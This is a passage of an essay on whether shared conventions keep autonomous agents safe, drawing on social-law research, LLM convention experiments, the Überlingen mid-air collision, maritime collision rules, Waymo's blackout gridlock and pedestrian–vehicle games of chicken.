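Suppose the convention is that the first to arrive goes first, and A arrived first. B expects A to go, so B scores 1 by waiting and −10 by going. B therefore waits, and it doesn't need to care about A or think the rule is fair to do so. Each robot would slightly prefer to be the one that goes first, which makes this less harmonious than choosing a side of the road, where drivers have no reason to favour either side. But once the convention has picked a robot, neither gains by deviating alone. (Agents that do gain by breaking a convention are a different problem.)

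Lewis thought that people usually also feel that others ought to conform, because someone who breaks a convention lets down those who relied on it. But coordination works without these moral attitudes. A robot with a hard-coded rule doesn't even need preferences or expectations, because its engineers have those and the robot only follows the rule they gave it.

A convention still has to suit the situation. Keeping right works in a corridor because it sends two robots that face each other toward opposite walls. A doorway that fits only one robot needs a rule that decides which goes first. "Give way to the robot on your right" works when two robots approach side by side, since only one of them has the other on its right. But when four robots reach a crossroads together, each has another on its right, so all four wait.

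### Traffic laws for a grid of robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for conventions that provably avoid such traps. They had in mind a planned building at Stanford University where individual members of the department would program the 100 or so robots sharing the floors. No one person could be expected to write all the programs, and robots that had to negotiate every encounter might do little else. The paper proposes a *social law*, a set of restrictions on actions, fixed in advance for all agents in a system so that their plans do not collide. Each programmer obeys the law and can rely on the others to obey it too.

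The test case is a floor divided into n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At every tick of a shared clock, each robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. Destinations arrive at random times.

Under Traffic Law 1, the robots need no sensors. They all follow one closed circuit that snakes along the rows and passes through every square. The law ensures safety because all the robots move one square per tick, so none catches up with the next. It also ensures liveness, because every robot eventually reaches every destination. But a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to go all the way round, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100 by 100 floor and grows with n² on an n by n floor.

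Traffic Law 2 assumes that each robot can detect others on the squares next to it. For m robots, the main roads run around blocks that measure 2m squares on each side. The roads are one-way, and neighbouring roads run in opposite directions. The robot that reaches a junction first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first, though favouring rows would have worked equally well. A robot may change between rows and columns only a small, fixed number of times before turning into the block that contains its destination.

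A robot enters a block along the bottom row and waits there for somewhat more than 2n ticks, long enough for the others to reach their destinations. It then crosses to the opposite corner in exactly 4m − 2 steps, passing through its destination on a route it can choose within limits. Because every crossing takes the same number of steps, a robot that entered the block earlier is always closer to the far corner than one that entered later, so the two are never on the same square.

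Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that nobody collides under this law. They also prove that a robot that would need t steps on an empty floor can reach its destination in t + 2n + o(n) ticks, where o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. For n = 100, the leading terms come to this:

| Steps needed on an empty floor | Traffic Law 1, worst case (n²) | Traffic Law 2 (t + 2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 210 |
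| 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 198 (corner to corner) | 10,000 | 398 |

A 100-step trip takes three times as long as it would on an empty floor, which is the factor Shoham and Tennenholtz give, but a ten-step trip takes 21 times as long. The leading terms also understate travel times under Traffic Law 2 on a floor this small. With ten robots, crossing a block takes 38 steps, and the part of the wait beyond 2n could easily be another 40 ticks. The 100-step trip might then take closer to 380 ticks than 300, which is still about 26 times faster than the worst case under Traffic Law 1.

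Nearly all the delay comes from the wait, during which the robots can switch themselves off to save energy. If they can start again quickly from a standstill, the designers can drop the wait. When the first move after a stop takes 1.5 ticks, the 100-step trip then takes about 150 ticks. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that good acceleration might therefore be worth more than an elaborate communication system. For crowded floors, with nearly as many robots as rows, they give another law under which a robot reaches any one destination within 4n ticks, or 400 here. The robots again need no sensors, but one with several destinations may need several laps.

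Robots under Traffic Law 2 still plan which destination to visit first and which roads to take, but they never have to work out another robot's goals or weigh anyone's interests. They need slightly more than strictly reactive rules, because they have to remember who reached a junction first and time their waits.

The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the robots share a clock, move exactly one square at a time and all obey the law, and that there are no people on the floor. The time limit for Traffic Law 2 also depends on the number of robots being small compared with n. If a robot breaks down under Traffic Law 1, the robot behind has no sensors and drives into it. Under Traffic Law 2, the robot behind may stop, so a queue forms on the one-way road and may never clear. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how vulnerable such a system is to robots that don't obey.

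### The cost of finding a good law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these traffic laws by hand. They also asked how hard it is for a computer to find a good law for any given set of agents.

In the general model, each agent has a set of possible states and actions, and the designers choose the states that agents may need to move between. A law is *useful* if, for any two of these chosen states, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to get it from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law can fail because it forbids too little for an agent to rely on the others, or so much that the agent has no way to reach its own goal.

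Finding a useful law is *NP-complete*. This means a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof uses pairs of actions that each work only if the law forbids the other. For example, driving on the right is safe only if the law forbids driving on the left, and vice versa. An agent must pass through a series of stages, each with three actions that might take it forward. The designers must choose what to forbid so that at least one action works at every stage, but a choice that helps at one stage can block progress at another. This is another form of 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem in logic. With 50 such pairs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would take about 36 years to check them all. Good search programs are far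 faster on many real problems, but not all.

Designers may be able to handle the computation because they do it only once. A robot plans routes all day, but a company can spend a month computing a traffic law that its robots then follow for years. People can also often see that a law is useful without any search. As Shoham and Tennenholtz point out, nobody has to simulate drivers' route planning to see the value of keeping right.

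Some versions of the problem are easier. A robot's state may split into separate parts, such as its location, the direction it faces and the position of its arm. If there are few enough parts, and only a few laws affect each one, a computer can find a useful law in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem.

Finding a useful law once is enough only while the system stays the same. If the company buys a different kind of robot or moves a wall, it may have to search again, and for a large enough system even months could be too little time. A useful law in this sense also need not be fair, since the definition requires only that every agent can get where it needs to go.

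### Conventions that nobody designed

Shoham and Tennenholtz also raised the possibility that if designers can't compute a law in advance, the agents might settle on one by trial and error. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

The experimenters ran a naming game with populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. The agents could see their last five interactions, but the experimenters didn't tell them that they belonged to a population, and they earned nothing for agreement across the group. The experimenters also shuffled the list of letters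 each time so that agents couldn't coordinate by picking the first one.

All four models reached a single shared letter, three of them by the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. When one model had only two letters to choose from, agents repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time if it had matched the other agent's, and switched letters 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. The prompt asked the models to think step by step, but a reactive rule of "keep what worked, otherwise copy the other agent" would have produced nearly the same early choices. In an older mathematical version of the game, agents that only store and delete words also reach agreement.

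The sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli say that they asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and that every answer was one opponent. A model that recalled only how to play with one partner would stick with the first letter that worked, and different pairs would then get stuck on different letters. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that the models were reciting a known result about groups. The models may still have learned from their training data to repeat what works, but the source of that habit makes little difference to premise 2.

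A later test reached a similar result. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the models that reached agreement did so between 2 and 28 times faster than the older mathematical version, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. One model failed to agree in one of its three runs. Some researchers distrust all social simulations with language models, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that such agents behave inconsistently and with bias. That is a serious problem for studies that use the models as stand-ins for people, but it matters less here because the question is how the models themselves behave.

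When agents could choose only between the letters Q and M, single agents with no memory showed no significant preference, yet each population tended to settle on one letter more often than the other. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this bias. In the model that the researchers examined most closely, agents leaned towards M by their third interaction, after different mixtures of matches and mismatches.

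Flint Ashery and co-authors then tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter to a population in full agreement. In one population of 48, a single such agent (about 2%) was enough to overturn the weaker letter. In another model's population, it took 67%, and a third model's population abandoned its weaker letter without any such agents. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) later studied other models in *Indirect tipping* and also found that the threshold depends on which two conventions compete. For one pair, they calculated that it was 3% in one direction and over 63% in the other.

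These experiments support premise 2, since agents can arrive at a convention with no designer and no moral reasoning. But vehicles couldn't safely learn this way on real roads. Two agents that choose at random between left and right fail to coordinate half the time, which carries a 50-point penalty in the game and could cause a crash on a road. Engineers would need to let the vehicles learn in simulation, or give them a braking rule that works whether or not they agree on a side.

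Vehicles that kept learning on the road would have another weakness. They could form a convention by copying one another, but the same copying might let a few vehicles that always did the opposite, perhaps because of a faulty update, lead the rest to switch. Robots with a hard-coded rule to keep right don't copy other robots, so a robot that drives on the left may run into them but can't change which side they use.

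## When conventions conflict or give no answer

A convention selects a safe outcome only if everyone involved follows the same one and it covers the situation. Premise 2 is therefore weakest when two accepted rules require different actions or when no rule settles what to do.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. One was a Russian Tupolev taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and one air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

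Each aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. TCAS first warns the pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so if one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend". The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

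*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

| Seconds before collision | Distance apart | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 km | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | 16 km | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | 13 km | TCAS issued "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
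| 29 | 11 km | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | 8 km | TCAS issued "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | 5 km | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | 3 km | TCAS issued "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone at two desks while technicians did maintenance on the radar system. His main telephone line was off, and so was the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes ahead. He gave his instruction at least a minute too late to keep the required separation. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he was dealing with a third aircraft and didn't notice the message.

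The Tupolev's pilots had just started descending when their TCAS issued a "climb" instruction. The copilot pointed this out. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller then cut the conversation short with a second call, in which he also said the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

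TCAS could have reversed both advisories once the Tupolev was clearly going the wrong way, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and stayed too close in altitude for that. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports that a later version of TCAS was developed to address problems with reversals, though older versions are still allowed in some airspace.

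### Two rules that would each have worked

The collision needed a particular mixture of rules. The Boeing descended about 1,100 feet before impact, and so did the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had instead responded to TCAS within five seconds and climbed at the standard 1,500 feet per minute, it would have gained about 750 feet. That gives a rough idea of how far apart they would have been in each case:

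| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing follows the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | about 1,850 feet | about 750 feet |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | collision | about 1,100 feet |

So either authority would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed it. Russia's published right-of-way rules contained yet another answer, under which a pilot who saw an aircraft on his left should descend and one who saw an aircraft on his right should climb. That would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, which is also safe. (BFU does not claim that the crew was applying this rule.)

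The written guidance on whether to follow the controller or TCAS was contradictory. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, left pilots free to use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS in one passage and prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS in another. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* attributes the accident largely to training, since one airline had taught its crews to put the controller before TCAS and the other had taught the reverse. That fits what the crews did, but the Tupolev's manual was less consistent than this explanation suggests.

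BFU concluded that ICAO had given pilots a freedom to decide that is incompatible with TCAS. Each advisory is safe only if the other crew obeys the matching one, so a pilot who follows his own judgement instead can make the other crew's advisory unsafe.

Moral reasoning seems unlikely to have helped, because everyone involved wanted the same outcome and nobody had to weigh one person's interests against another's. BFU suggests that the Tupolev's commander may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. Had he known this, a few seconds of ordinary reasoning might have led him to climb. If he didn't, it was understandable that he trusted a controller who could apparently see both aircraft on radar, and BFU accepts that the decision looked correct from his point of view.

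### The rule that aviation adopted

ICAO's 1997 training guidance, which ICAO (2002) quoted in a letter to governments that August, already gave pilots the right answer, which was to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. But the guidance was an attachment to a letter about training, while the main procedures still allowed pilots to decide for themselves. The guidance wasn't common knowledge, and a convention has to be common knowledge to work.

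There had also been a warning on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Air Lines jets nearly collided after a controller confused their flight numbers and told the wrong one to descend. That jet's TCAS issued a climb advisory, but its crew kept descending, while the other jet descended on its own advisory. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

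ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) links the two cases and describes the amendments that followed. Under the amended rules, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard it only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about stalling, wind shear or the ground take precedence.

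The fix therefore mostly consisted of ranking existing rules. It reduced pilots' discretion and required no additional moral reasoning, though they must still judge when the exception for danger applies. Pilots may not follow even a clear rule, so IFALPA still urges training them to obey an advisory when they think they can see the other aircraft.

### Three ships and rules written for two

Shipping has kept more of the discretion that aviation removed. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) mostly assign duties to pairs of vessels. When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must *give way* by turning or slowing early and clearly. The other must *stand on*, keeping its course and speed so that the first can predict where it will be. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it is passing, and two ships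 meeting head-on both turn to starboard.

These duties can conflict when a third ship arrives. Suppose ship A is heading north, B is coming from the east and C from the west, and all three will reach the same point at the same time.

- A must give way to B but hold its course for C.
- B must hold its course for A but turn to starboard for C, which it is meeting head-on.
- C must give way to A and turn to starboard for B, and a single turn does both.

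A and B each have two duties and can't carry out both. All three ships can pass safely if they turn to starboard in good time and circle the meeting point like cars on a roundabout. But A and B then have to break their duty to stand on, and the pairwise rules don't assure either of them that the other ships will also turn. Five ships make ten pairs, so there are more chances for duties to clash.

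Rule 2 of the COLREGs is supposed to cover such cases. It requires crews to take account of special circumstances "which may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". It also holds them responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary good seamanship requires, so a captain can't excuse a collision by saying that he kept his course and speed as instructed.

This resembles the freedom that ICAO withdrew from pilots, and it carries the same risk. If two ships decide that the danger justifies departing from the rules, they may turn into each other. In 1956 the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* approached each other off Massachusetts, partly in fog. One turned to port to widen the gap, the other to starboard for the same reason, and they collided.

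The present rules reduce this risk by limiting the exceptions. Under Rule 17, a ship that should stand on may act once the other is clearly failing to give way, and must act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. If it acts in a crossing, it should still avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side if it can, because the other ship will probably be turning to starboard.

Ships can also be allowed more discretion because they usually have more time. Two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots each approach each other at about 21 knots. If they are two nautical miles apart, they have nearly six minutes before they would collide, compared with about 35 seconds for the crews over Überlingen.

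### Can Rule 2 be a reactive rule?

Engineers can partly define "immediate danger" by a measurement, such as how soon the ships will be closest and how near they will then be. A program could check this every second and, when the figures fall below a threshold, sound an alarm or switch from keeping course and speed to turning away. A good threshold depends on how tightly the other ship can turn, which the program may have to guess, but a cautious guess would do.

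Choosing how to depart from the rules is harder. When the usual turn to starboard leads towards a sandbank or a third ship, the program must find another action. A fixed table could cover common layouts, but the number of combinations grows quickly with every ship and stretch of shallow water. Most engineers therefore use a planner. Tor Arne Johansen, Tristan Perez and Andrea Cristofaro published one in 2016 that simulates several changes of course and speed. It scores each for the risk of collision, adds a penalty if the ship would break the COLREGs, and picks the action with the lowest total. Since the penalty is finite, the ship will break a rule when obeying it looks dangerous enough.

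That is deliberation, but not necessarily moral deliberation. By choosing the size of the penalty, the designers decide in advance how much danger justifies a departure.

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff translated several of the COLREGs into formal logic and restricted a learning program to actions they could verify as compliant. In simulated encounters their program never collided, whereas versions without this restriction often broke the rules and collided. The result is encouraging for the rules they could formalise. A complete formal version of Rule 2 would also have to define "special circumstances", a phrase the rule includes to cover what its drafters could not list.

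The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has mostly left this problem to people. A review it completed in 2021 favoured keeping the COLREGs as the reference point for autonomous ships, with as few changes as possible. While drafting its code for such ships, the IMO decided that each must have a responsible human master, who may be ashore. The draft code also requires designers to define the conditions in which a ship can operate and a fallback state for when it leaves those conditions, much like a driverless car's minimal risk condition. In 2025 the IMO planned a voluntary code for 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032.

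So the ship's program can handle ordinary encounters, and a person can exercise the judgement that Rule 2 requires. This division is sensible if the program detects in time that it needs help and the person isn't already busy with other ships. Driverless taxis in San Francisco recently had problems because the people who were supposed to help them were busy with other taxis.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

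On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and cites local reports that they blocked intersections and made the gridlock worse. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it on Sunday evening.

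The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a confirmation check before it proceeds. This worked during small outages. On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

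A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose the people who answer can handle ten requests a minute and twelve arrive. After half an hour 60 requests are waiting, and a new one will take six minutes to reach the front. (These numbers are invented, because Waymo gives neither the number of requests nor the number of staff.)

The convention of taking turns at a four-way stop may also have failed at some junctions, because pedestrians may keep crossing without leaving a gap. One rider told The Drive that many people were crossing because the lights were out, and he thought his car didn't know what to do. He gave up after several minutes and walked. His explanation is a guess, but a car that gives way to every pedestrian could easily wait a very long time at such a corner.

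Fortune (2025) reports that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure, and that the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman found the scale of the disruption concerning. Other drivers can get around one stopped car, but hundreds of cars with the same program, all unsure for the same reason, can jam a district and obstruct emergency vehicles.

It's difficult to say how badly the rule failed, because Waymo's figure of 7,000 counts successful crossings and the company doesn't report how many cars got stuck or for how long. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about the jams and other recent incidents.

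Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Like ICAO, it made the convention more precise. The likely drawback is that a person will check fewer crossings, perhaps including some where the car has misjudged the situation.

### What more precise rules cost

A more precise convention adds almost no work at run time, because the agent looks up what to do and doesn't have to send a message or wait for a reply. It does make more work for the people who write the rules and for those who must get everyone to adopt them.

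How long adoption takes depends on who controls the agents. Waymo announced its update three days after the lights went out, because it runs the whole fleet. ICAO had to consult governments, and its new standard for airline manuals took effect in November 2003, almost three years after the near-collision in Japan. The aircraft collided over Überlingen about halfway through that period. Robots from many manufacturers would probably be closer to the ICAO case.

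Each new rule can also conflict with the old ones. Ten rules make 45 pairs to check, and 40 make 780. Ranking all the rules settles every conflict between them, although the higher rule may sometimes be the wrong one to follow. When no rule applies, a ranking doesn't help, and neither would a social law that its designers computed for different situations.

### What negotiation costs

The other option is to let the agents agree on a rule themselves. Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, argue that a designer can't foresee every encounter between machines from different makers. Under their proposal, agents play many different games together, remember which agents they have met, and simulate the consequences of their possible actions. An agent can propose a rule for some context, and the others can accept or reject it. A rule that lasts through repeated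 games becomes part of a shared code of conduct.

Nallur and Collier present no results, so it's unclear whether the agents would agree, or whether people would find the resulting code acceptable. They suggest developers could use the process before deploying a system. In that case the agreed rules would be as quick to follow as any other convention, but might not cover a situation that never came up in the games.

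Agents that negotiate during an encounter could handle unforeseen situations, but negotiating takes time. Over Überlingen, the controller's first call took almost eight seconds, during which the aircraft came nearly three kilometres closer together. The Boeing's crew could not report their descent until 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the radio channel was busy, and the two pilots then began speaking at once. Even at sea, where there is more time, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warns crews against relying on radio to agree on how to pass, because they may waste valuable minutes or reach an agreement with the wrong ship.

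Machines can exchange messages much faster if they have little to settle. TCAS units have to agree only on which aircraft goes up and which goes down. If both choose the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address switches. This convention, which engineers wrote beforehand, guarantees that the negotiation ends.

A broader negotiation would need similar conventions for what the messages mean, how long to wait and who gives way if the talks fail. It also can't include a pedestrian without a transmitter or a car whose radio is broken. So designers still need a default rule for when no reply comes, and that rule has to work even if hundreds of agents use it at the same time.

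## Agents with reasons to break or exploit the rules

Both crews over Überlingen wanted to avoid a collision and only needed to know which rule to follow. Premise 3, that enough agents comply, is harder to defend when an agent gains by breaking a rule or by exploiting others who follow it.

### What each side stands to gain

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road with no markings. Each cell in the table gives A's score and then B's. (These scores, like those in the next two tables, are only illustrative.)

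| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A keeps left** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a *coordination problem*, a situation in which everyone does well by choosing matching actions and nobody gains by deviating alone. Once drivers keep right, they have reason to continue without enforcement, because a driver who broke the convention would be in the crash too.

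A pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing together are in a different situation, which game theorists call *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | 2, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Neither side gains by breaking an established convention alone, as at the doorway, but the convention favours the side it lets go first. The side that
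has to wait therefore has a reason to want a different convention, or to step out early and make the other side give way.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Adam Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Super Bowl spectators who have each told their self-driving car to be at the kerb when they come out. A car can wait in a car park until its owner calls, or creep along the last block as slowly as possible.

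| | B waits in a car park | B creeps along the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits in a car park** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A creeps along the kerb** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Creeping earns a car one more point than waiting, whatever the other car does, but if both creep, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both waited. This is a *social dilemma*: each agent gains by deviating, but all are worse off if everyone does. "Wait in the car park" can't be a convention in Lewis's sense, because a car does better by breaking the rule even when everyone else keeps it.

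With more cars, owners are just as tempted to let their cars creep, and the damage is greater. Suppose creeping saves an owner five minutes and delays every other owner by a hundredth of a second. If all 70,000 spectators' cars creep, each owner saves five minutes but loses nearly 12 to the other cars' creeping. Yet an owner who sends her car to the car park instead loses almost five minutes and makes no noticeable difference to anyone else.

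The gridlock in this example destroys liveness but causes no collisions, so a defender of the sufficiency claim could say that it has nothing to do with safety. But safety margins can produce the same kind of dilemma. Millard-Ball suggests that self-driving cars might cut in front of one another, relying on the other car to brake. Each car that does this gets ahead a little, but all of them then drive with smaller gaps.

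### Why people might exploit a careful car

Millard-Ball's main argument is that a pedestrian crossing the street can step out in front of a self-driving car with impunity if the car has enough room to brake. On most streets, he writes, pedestrians yield to cars even where pedestrians have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver, and it obeys the law.

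In the crossing table, let p be the chance that the car fails to stop. The pedestrian's average payoff is 2(1 − p) − 1,000p for stepping out and 1 − p for waiting, so stepping out is better only if p is below about 1 in 1,000. A few inattentive drivers are therefore enough to keep a sensible pedestrian on the pavement. If the cars fail only once in a million times, the same pedestrian has no reason to wait, so safer cars end up giving way more often.

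UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* reports that in Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian yielded to an ordinary car but won against a self-driving one. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the argument depends on some assumptions, such as pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves. That is easy while the cars carry spinning sensors on their roofs, but it might become harder.

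Millard-Ball doesn't treat the result as a disaster. Planners could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could accept slower cars and design streets around pedestrians. Where pedestrians already have the legal right of way, "exploiting" the car partly means using a right they had been too afraid to use.

### What people have done so far

Surveys and simulations have produced mixed evidence on whether pedestrians take more risks in front of self-driving cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, includes two examples in its table of earlier work. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers. But when 60 people in Versailles crossed a virtual street, they hesitated in front of self-driving cars and took longer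 to cross. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what people would do, and virtual streets have problems too. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) notes that participants might step out at once because they expect the car always to stop.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) used a real vehicle that didn't always yield. Whenever the vehicle and a pedestrian were due to reach the same point at about the same time, it chose randomly between full speed and half speed every half second. The odds came from the solution to a repeated game of chicken. The vehicle was more likely to yield as the two got closer, but there was always some chance that it would keep going. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings, and pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments.

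That percentage is weak evidence about real streets, because the experimenter repeatedly moved the vehicle's starting point to keep the contests close. The vehicle also drove at only 0.2 m/s, and participants had to take tiny steps. They behaved as if a collision, or a near miss, were about as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect the equivalent delay in real traffic to be millions of seconds.

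The three emergency stops may be more informative. The people involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the human operator who could stop the vehicle, and that they wouldn't have been so aggressive without an operator there. Three cases are very few, but they fit Millard-Ball's prediction that some people push harder when they know the vehicle will stop.

The evidence from real streets is mostly anecdotal. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, claims that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are starting to learn that a driverless car won't insist on its right of way, but it gives no figures. Waymo (2023) describes new audio alerts for people who come too close and block its cars, so blocking happens often enough that the company built a response to it. It is still unclear how often people block the cars on purpose.

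The cars also do not always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test in which the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't. Fowler answered that California law requires cars to stop. Electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reported that Waymo had since reprogrammed its cars to drive more assertively, because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic.

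Waymo gave traffic flow as its reason and didn't mention exploitation, but the change is what one would expect from the game of chicken, since a car that sometimes goes first gets through. The change also means that premise 3 can fail on the machine's side. If Fowler is right about the law, Waymo, which has a commercial reason to keep its cars moving, was running cars that broke a rule made to protect pedestrians.

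### The robot that finds every path unsafe

A robot can also get stuck among people who aren't trying to exploit it. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010.

Suppose three people walk side by side towards a robot in a hall 6 m wide. Each person and the robot are half a metre wide, and the people are evenly spaced, which leaves gaps of about 1.1 m between them and along the walls. The robot can't predict exactly where they will walk, so it allows for each of them to drift 20 cm to either side for every second it looks ahead. If it looks two seconds ahead, the gaps between people shrink to about 33 cm, too narrow for the robot, but the gaps along the walls are still about 73 cm, so it heads for a wall. If it looks four seconds ahead, the gaps along the walls are too narrow as well, and the robot stops.

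In a corridor only 3 m wide, the same three people leave gaps of about 38 cm, so even a robot that knew exactly where each would walk if it weren't there would find no way through. If the person nearest one wall moved 30 cm closer to that wall, the robot would just fit, and people routinely make room for each other this way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) makes the general point that even perfect prediction of each individual doesn't prevent freezing unless the robot also models cooperation.

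Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the drinks. Diners hardly noticed it at first, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

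| Method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Expects people to make room | 89 | 28% |
| Expects people to make room and estimates where they are going | 108 | 19% |

The planner that predicted each person separately often crept along the walls and got into trouble there. The best planner had more of its runs in thin crowds, which made its overall failure rate look better. At its failure rate for each density, it would have failed in about 32% of runs in the crowds that the first planner faced. Even after this adjustment, expecting cooperation seems to have roughly halved the failures.

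Trautman and colleagues also tried a reactive planner, which drove straight towards the goal at the fastest speed that looked safe. By design, it was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin. In this close to direct test of reactive rules among people, the rule kept everyone safe but lost liveness. A reactive planner that could steer might have done better.

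Newer methods build the expectation of cooperation into the robot's planning. In *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) assign probabilities to a range of possible paths for the robot and each person. The program repeatedly lowers the probability of paths that would bring someone too close to the others' likely paths, until none of them would do better by changing alone. It runs in real time on a small onboard computer, and the researchers report that it matches people's performance on recorded pedestrian data.

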